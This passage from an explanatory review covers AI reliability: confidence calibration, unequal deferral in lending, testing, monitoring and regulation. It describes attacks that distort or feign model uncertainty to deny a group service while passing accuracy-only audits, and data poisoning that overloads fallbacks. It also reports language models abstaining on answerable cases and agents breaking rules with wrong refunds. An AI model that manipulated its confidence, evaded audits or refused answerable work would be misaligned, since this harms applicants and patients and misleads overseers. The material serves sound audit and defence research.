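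The match between wording and internal confidence averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 for two of the models, depending on how confidence was estimated, where 1 is a perfect match. Training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match, and prompts that had helped other models mostly failed. The estimates of internal confidence also disagreed. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, they averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, so it isn't clear which one the wording should match.

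Even if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, the wording could still be a poor guide to accuracy. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right on 76% of a set of legal questions but only 6% of Humanity's Last Exam. Its wording was almost equally decisive on both, at 0.67 and 0.68, and two of the three estimates of its internal confidence were slightly higher on the exam. The decisiveness and confidence figures are averages over reasoning steps, and a step can be sound even if the final answer is wrong. Still, the wording would have given readers little warning that the exam answers were much less accurate. A confidence score recalibrated on questions with known answers is a safer basis for a decision than wording.

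### Unequal deferral

A system with an acceptable overall deferral rate can still defer some groups far more often than others. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from people in groups with little credit history. If the system defers 14% of these and 4% of the rest, it defers 140 + 360 = 500 applications, or 5%. These groups make up 10% of applicants but 28% of those who have to wait.

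*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that lending models are likely to be more uncertain about groups for which past discrimination has left lenders with sparse or noisy data. A threshold on entropy applies the same rule to everyone, but it sends people from these groups to manual review more often. They then wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer reads the application. The loan officer also doesn't see the model's prediction, which may be useful even when it is uncertain.

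The argument draws on earlier studies and two hypothetical cases, one about credit and one about the risk of reoffending, with no new experiment. Tests of CLIP and SigLIP on Waterbirds directly show unequal deferral, but researchers have studied its consequences less. Jones and colleagues showed that abstention can lower worst-group accuracy, but they left the downsides of abstaining and the fairness of unequal answer rates to later work.

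Deferral isn't always a disadvantage. A patient whose X-ray goes to a radiologist may get better care than one whom the model confidently misdiagnoses. In criminal sentencing, Sargeant and colleagues treat the judge's unaided decision as the normal procedure and any use of a model as a change that needs justification.

Their legal analysis concerns the United Kingdom, where the Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. They think an entropy threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because entropy depends on many things besides a person's group. It could be indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would have to show that withholding uncertain predictions reduces errors, and that less discriminatory alternatives,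 such as recalibrating the model or setting separate thresholds for different groups, would not be enough.

Sargeant and colleagues instead favour *selective friction*, in which the system shows every prediction but adds a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. All applicants then go through the same process, and the loan officer keeps the information. They consider this easier to defend legally than withholding the prediction, but say nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions.

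A flag could also harm the people it is meant to protect. If the model predicts with low confidence that an applicant will repay, the loan officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides of algorithms are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off. The income study suggests that people may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that a prediction is right.

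The law may also encourage reviews that change nothing. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, decisions with meaningful human involvement avoid the safeguards for fully automated ones, so a company has a reason to include a reviewer who simply approves the model's answers. To discourage this, Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the entropy, whether the system raised a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed.

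### Altered and feigned uncertainty

When a model's confidence determines how a case is handled, some people have a reason to manipulate it. Rabanser shows that this can hide errors or deny people a service while the model stays highly accurate. Raising confidence lets wrong answers pass the threshold, and lowering it sends correct ones to review.

An attacker can distort a model's confidence by altering its inputs. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that such changes can make confidence very unreliable without affecting accuracy, even in classifiers trained to resist attacks on their accuracy. A test that measures only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. The paper proposes calculating how far an attacker could move the confidence of each prediction, then combining these ranges into an upper bound on the calibration error. The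 bound applies only to a stated kind of attack.

The operator of a system can also feign uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest lender that wants to turn away a particular group without openly refusing them. The lender lowers the model's confidence for that group, so the system sends its members into a long and demanding review. The researchers showed that this is possible on several data sets.

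| Task | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from photographs | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 |

Accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing. The calibration error rose because the model still predicted the targeted cases correctly, but now with low confidence. The average calibration error can remain small, however, so an auditor should look at each bin. For loan repayment, the average was only 0.029 after the change, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 in the bin that held the targeted cases.

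To do so, the auditor needs the model's true outputs, and a company may not want to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled cases.
2. The company commits to one model, which it cannot then change without detection.
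3. For each case, it proves that the reported probabilities come from that model.
4. It proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a published limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

This took about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model but an estimated 333 seconds per photograph for the age model. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

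The check works only if the reference set contains enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. A failed audit also doesn't prove dishonesty, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. The CIFAR-100 result may make detection look easier than it is. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most about 0.02, but the ECE rose by 0.116, so either the confidence of other cases changed too or the reference set contained far more targeted cases. A more precise manipulation would raise the ECE less. The audit also can't detect an operator who leaves the model alone and makes the review process unpleasant instead.

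Feigned uncertainty and overload can also occur together. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work in which outsiders tampered with training data so that many inputs triggered the fallback. Using the fallback that often can make a service slow or expensive to run.

### Do the benefits outweigh the costs?

Studies that measure the benefits of acting on uncertainty tend to leave out some of the drawbacks, so nobody can yet say how often the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. For example, Gupta's test on IT requests used a fixed cost for each request sent to a person and left out queues.

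*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) comes closer to measuring the overall effect. In this study, clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which had three possible causes. When the system withheld potentially harmful predictions and indicated that it had abstained, wrong AI advice did less harm overall, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment that the patient needed. The experiment assumed that the system could identify the harmful predictions. A real system would miss some of them and withhold some useful ones.

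Language models often abstain in the wrong cases. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested them on psychiatric cases, some of which experts considered too incomplete for a diagnosis. Even when explicitly allowed to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the incomplete cases. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of them, but abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information. Letting that model decide when to abstain would send many patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

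The balance also depends on how often conditions become bad and how much a delay costs. In the example with room for 600 reviews a day, suppose the model would get 20% of the 500 deferred cases wrong. If an error costs 1,000 and a review costs 50, perfect reviewers would save 100,000 − 25,000 = 75,000 on an ordinary day. One day with 3,000 deferrals creates a backlog in which cases wait a total of 30,000 days. Leaving aside the errors that reviewers prevent among the extra cases, a delay cost of 10 per case per day adds up to 300,000, which cancels the savings from four ordinary days. At 100 per case per day, the delays cancel the savings from forty.

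## How should such a system be tested before and after release?

A test on labelled images measures only the model. Long queues and reviewers who follow wrong answers are failures of the whole system, so engineers have to test that too. Pan and colleagues set out a programme for this, based on methods that reliability engineers already use for machines. In outline, engineers should:

1. Define what counts as a failure, and under what conditions the system will work.
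2. List the ways it could fail, with a control for each.
3. Test it before release, in ordinary and in difficult conditions.
4. Monitor it in use.
5. Correct the failures that occur, and retest after changes.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the bodies that advise the American government on science, gives a similar sequence for systems whose failures can injure people. It adds that the testing team should be separate from the development team and collect its own data.

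### Defining failure and the conditions of use

Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.95 and sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. A missed case of pneumonia is clearly a failure. Pan and colleagues also count an unacceptable process as a failure, even when the result is right. The hospital could therefore define three failures:

- The system reports "no pneumonia" for a patient who has it.
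- A doubtful X-ray waits more than an hour for a radiologist.
- The system answers for an X-ray outside its operating conditions, such as one of a child, even if the answer is right.

The operating conditions might be frontal X-rays of adults from two named scanners, with a radiologist on duty. Engineers also need an *operating profile*, which states how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures a classifier's reliability by the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from that profile. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of X-rays of standing patients and 8% of those from a portable bedside machine. It would be wrong on 2.6% of X-rays in an emergency department where 10% come from the portable machine, and on 6.8% in an intensive care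 unit where 80% do.

Somebody must also decide what failure rate is acceptable. Dong and colleagues propose using existing principles of safety regulation, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as the people or the conventional system it replaces. To apply that rule, the hospital would have to measure, before installing the classifier, how often its radiologists miss pneumonia and how long patients wait.

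### A failure mode and effects analysis

A *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a table of the ways a system could fail, which engineers draw up before any of them happens. Pan and colleagues give a general version for AI systems that lists causes, warning signs and controls. A short one for the X-ray system might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
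| Spurious cue | In training, a hospital's marker usually went with pneumonia | The system misses pneumonia in patients whose X-rays lack the marker | Answers change when engineers mask the marker or add one | Retrain on data without the link, and set a minimum accuracy for each group |
| Overconfidence | Pneumonia became rarer, or a new scanner changed the images | Wrong answers pass the 0.95 threshold | More than 5% of a random sample of automatic answers are wrong | Send every X-ray to a radiologist until engineers have recalibrated the model |
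| Failed fallback | More doubtful X-rays arrive than the radiologists can read | Seriously ill patients wait | The oldest X-ray in the queue nears the one-hour limit | Call in reserve readers, and sort the queue by urgency |

Learning an irrelevant association can inflate a model's confidence, so testers cannot use that confidence as a warning sign. The National Academies recommend altering backgrounds or other irrelevant parts of an image to see whether the answer changes. They mention a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. If a classifier recognises a hospital by both a marker and the texture of its images, masking the marker would not reveal its use of texture, so engineers should also compare accuracy across groups.

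A checklist makes omissions from the table less likely. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure, including changed conditions, ordinary image corruption and unrealistic testing. None of the six concerns the people who work with the system. Pan and colleagues add causes that do, such as unclear rules for passing a case to a person and reviewers who trust the machine too much.

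Engineers can decide which failures to deal with first by multiplying the probability of each by its cost. The one-day surge in the previous section caused delays that cost 300,000. If that happens once in ten years, its expected cost is 30,000 a year, compared with 20,000 for 20 missed diagnoses a year at 1,000 each. But a rare disaster can have a low expected cost. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so the worst failures need a separate limit.

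The table also lists failures separately, although they may have a common cause. A new scanner could make the classifier overconfident on some X-rays and uncertain about many others, so wrong answers could get through while the radiologists are too busy to notice them.

### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

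p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of no failures in 3,000 tests would be less than 5%.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If X-rays from the portable machine make up 5% of the 3,000, only 150 clean tests apply to them, and their bound is 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 such X-rays, and a random sample would need 60,000 X-rays to include that many. Rare diseases cause the same problem. The Indiana collection in the first section had 3,807 X-rays but only 39 with a pneumonia label. A classifier that caught all 39 could still be missing up to 7.4% of cases.

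A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Engineers who fix a failure need new test cases, because a clean result on the old ones may show only that the fix works for those cases. They also need to count independent cases. If the 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients, and the system tends to get all of a patient's X-rays right or all of them wrong, the bound is closer to 1%.

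The first section's example of a reliability claim was a 95% probability of missing no more than two cases of pneumonia in the next 1,000 X-rays. For this claim to be true, the system must miss pneumonia in at most about 0.08% of all X-rays. Demonstrating that rate would take about 3,700 X-rays without a miss.

Some required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers reach such targets partly by combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, both will fail once in a million cases if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if they always fail together. Pan and colleagues warn against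 multiplying the rates without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Random test cases rarely include the most dangerous conditions. Reliability engineers therefore use *accelerated testing*, which puts a product under unusual stress. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues describe running more tasks and worsening the inputs and surroundings. The hospital could try blurred images, simulate a network failure, and send the radiologists six times the usual number of doubtful X-rays to see how long the queue takes to clear. This last test checks the fallback, which cannot be tested with a data set of images.

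Dong and colleagues distinguish testing that looks for as many faults as possible from testing that estimates reliability. To estimate the failure rate in use from stress-test results, testers need the operating profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of blurred images but only 1% of its images are blurred, those errors add 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate.

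The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and checking the error rate and calibration in each, with stricter limits where errors do more harm. Engineers should also test how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs and departures from its operating conditions. Such a test assumes that its unfamiliar cases resemble those the system will meet later, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before release. This is a reason to release a system gradually. Pan and colleagues would begin with tasks in which a person confirms every result, and allow irreversible actions only after the controls have worked in the field.

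### When the same task gives different results

The pneumonia classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it gets the same image, but an AI agent built on a language model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Running each task once therefore cannot show how consistent the agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed on about 90% of tasks in a single run. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it completes 90% of them all five times.

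*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and ran every task five times. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

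Where possible, they used the setting that should make a model always pick its most probable next word. Results still varied because of rounding differences and changing loads on the providers' computers. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. The table groups their twelve measures.

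| Property | What they measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, types of action, order of actions and use of resources | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Already near the maximum for failures and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | Better calibration; better discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
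| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Fewer violations |

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, but discrimination worsened on GAIA in some of the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Over the two years, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On both, it rose less than accuracy.

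The scoring method partly explains that last result. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety so that good average behaviour cannot hide a rare disaster. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so their robustness scores had little room to rise. The predictability score is just the Brier score, which improves with accuracy even if confidence becomes no more informative.

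The measure of consistent outcomes is more direct evidence, but it scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores 0.36. An agent with the same accuracy that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, and so does an agent that fails at everything. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Some of the smaller models may instead have scored well because they failed on the same tasks every time.

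The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, and 26 tasks are too few for precise comparisons. Each benchmark used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Developers who want the highest accuracy may need settings that make outputs more random, in which case the study overestimates how consistent their agents would be.

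### Would more capable models make these measures unnecessary?

As the first section noted, a capable model is sure to be reliable only if it is perfectly accurate, and Rabanser and colleagues add that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Such studies are therefore still useful, despite the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent's average accuracy is a and its runs on each task are independent, the share of tasks it completes five times in a row must lie between a⁵ and a. At 90% accuracy, that range is 59% to 90%. At 99%, it is 95% to 99%, so a separate measure can add much less. Accuracy alone still doesn't show how harmful the remaining failures are, or whether the agent gives any warning of them.

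Recent evidence suggests that the gap remains wide even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. They scored 100% when one success among several tries was enough, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

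These percentages do not describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries, which made the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas every time. They also argue that agents that work more independently should meet a higher standard. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it works alone.

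### Improving one measure may not improve another

The best evidence that reliability measures can change independently comes from image classifiers. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examined the five measures listed in the first section, including calibration and resistance to tampering. According to CSET, which funded the work, the researchers tested more than 500 models on recognising animal species, detecting cancer and classifying land use from satellite images.

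Almost every change to training improved only one measure. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models more accurate on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar images. Methods designed to improve calibration generally improved nothing else. The main exception was pre-training on other data, which improved the other measures but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar images.

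The models date from 2023 or earlier, and all worked with images. Still, the agents in the more recent study show a similar split between calibration and discrimination. A hospital should therefore test every property it depends on. CSET also warns that improving the measures in a test may not affect unmeasured ones, such as performance in actual use.

### Monitoring after release

Without knowing patients' diagnoses, a hospital can track how the images change, how many X-rays the system defers, how often radiologists overrule it and how long the queue is. It can also run a fixed set of labelled X-rays through the system every night. That would reveal a faulty software update, but not a change in the patients.

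Confident errors are harder to catch because nobody reviews those cases, and a change in what an image means for the diagnosis shows up only in outcomes. A random audit can detect both. Suppose a radiologist reads ten randomly chosen cases a day, or 300 a month, that the system answered automatically, without seeing its answers. If 1% of the automatic answers are wrong, the audit will find about three errors a month, and if the rate rises to 4%, about twelve. An alarm set at eight or more errors a month would go off falsely in about one month in 90, and would detect the higher rate within a month about 91% of the time. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, and the audit could miss a change confined to a small group.

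The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each alarm. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that grow with the severity of the problem, from keeping more detailed records to requiring a person's confirmation or stopping the system. They suggest judging the monitoring by the serious failures it misses, its false alarms, and the time it takes to detect and contain a problem.

A count of failures means little without a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show this with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The table gives the number of times a car left autonomous mode.

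| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo reported the most events but had the lowest rate, because its cars drove much farther. Its small monthly improvement could easily be due to chance, because the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. Without a correction for this extra variation, the improvement looks almost statistically significant. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the correction. A falling rate would not prove that the cars became safer, since these reports leave out dangerous behaviour that did not end autonomous mode.

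### Retesting after a change

Evidence from tests applies to the exact system that engineers tested. The National Academies note that small changes to data, settings or surroundings can have very large effects on a system with learned parts. Pan and colleagues would document every change to a model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it could affect. For the X-ray system, the rules might be:

| Change | What to test again |
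|---|---|
| New scanner | Accuracy, calibration and answer rate on its images |
| Retrained model | Everything that depends on the model, on new cases |
| New confidence threshold | Errors among automatic answers, and the length of the queue |
| Fewer radiologists on duty | The fallback at its busiest |
| New kind of patient | Accuracy and calibration for that group |

Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair. Engineers record each failure and its cause, make a correction, and compare failure rates before and after. The comparison needs many cases. If a repair halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testing 1,000 cases each time would give about ten failures before the repair and five after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI system that changes itself would need the same process, with a version number and independent tests for every update it keeps.

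A *reliability case* is a written argument that brings this evidence together. It includes the system's function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measures, test results, monitoring and limits, and the changes that would make the evidence out of date. In its case, the hospital might state that the system missed no pneumonia in 3,000 X-rays of adults from two scanners, that only 150 of those X-rays came from the portable machine, and that the results do not apply to children or other scanners.

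### What standards and laws require

Safety standards already call for arguments of this kind. The National Academies describe IEC 61508, an international standard for managing risk in programmable electronic systems, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. UL 4600 requires a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The National Academies conclude that current machine learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, because they do not account for rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The National Academies also find little in standards, research or engineering practice about how to evaluate such systems once they are in use.

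In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations to assign responsibility, describe the context of use, and measure and manage risks. Pan and colleagues stress that following such a framework does not by itself support a claim of reliability, which requires measured results for the exact system in use.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its research service updated in October 2026, says the law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a regulation adopted in 2026 postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The other high-risk systems, which are parts of products that already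 have their own safety rules, have until August 2028. An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would probably belong to this later group.

The delay leaves the duties in place, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers those duties excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only provide more time.
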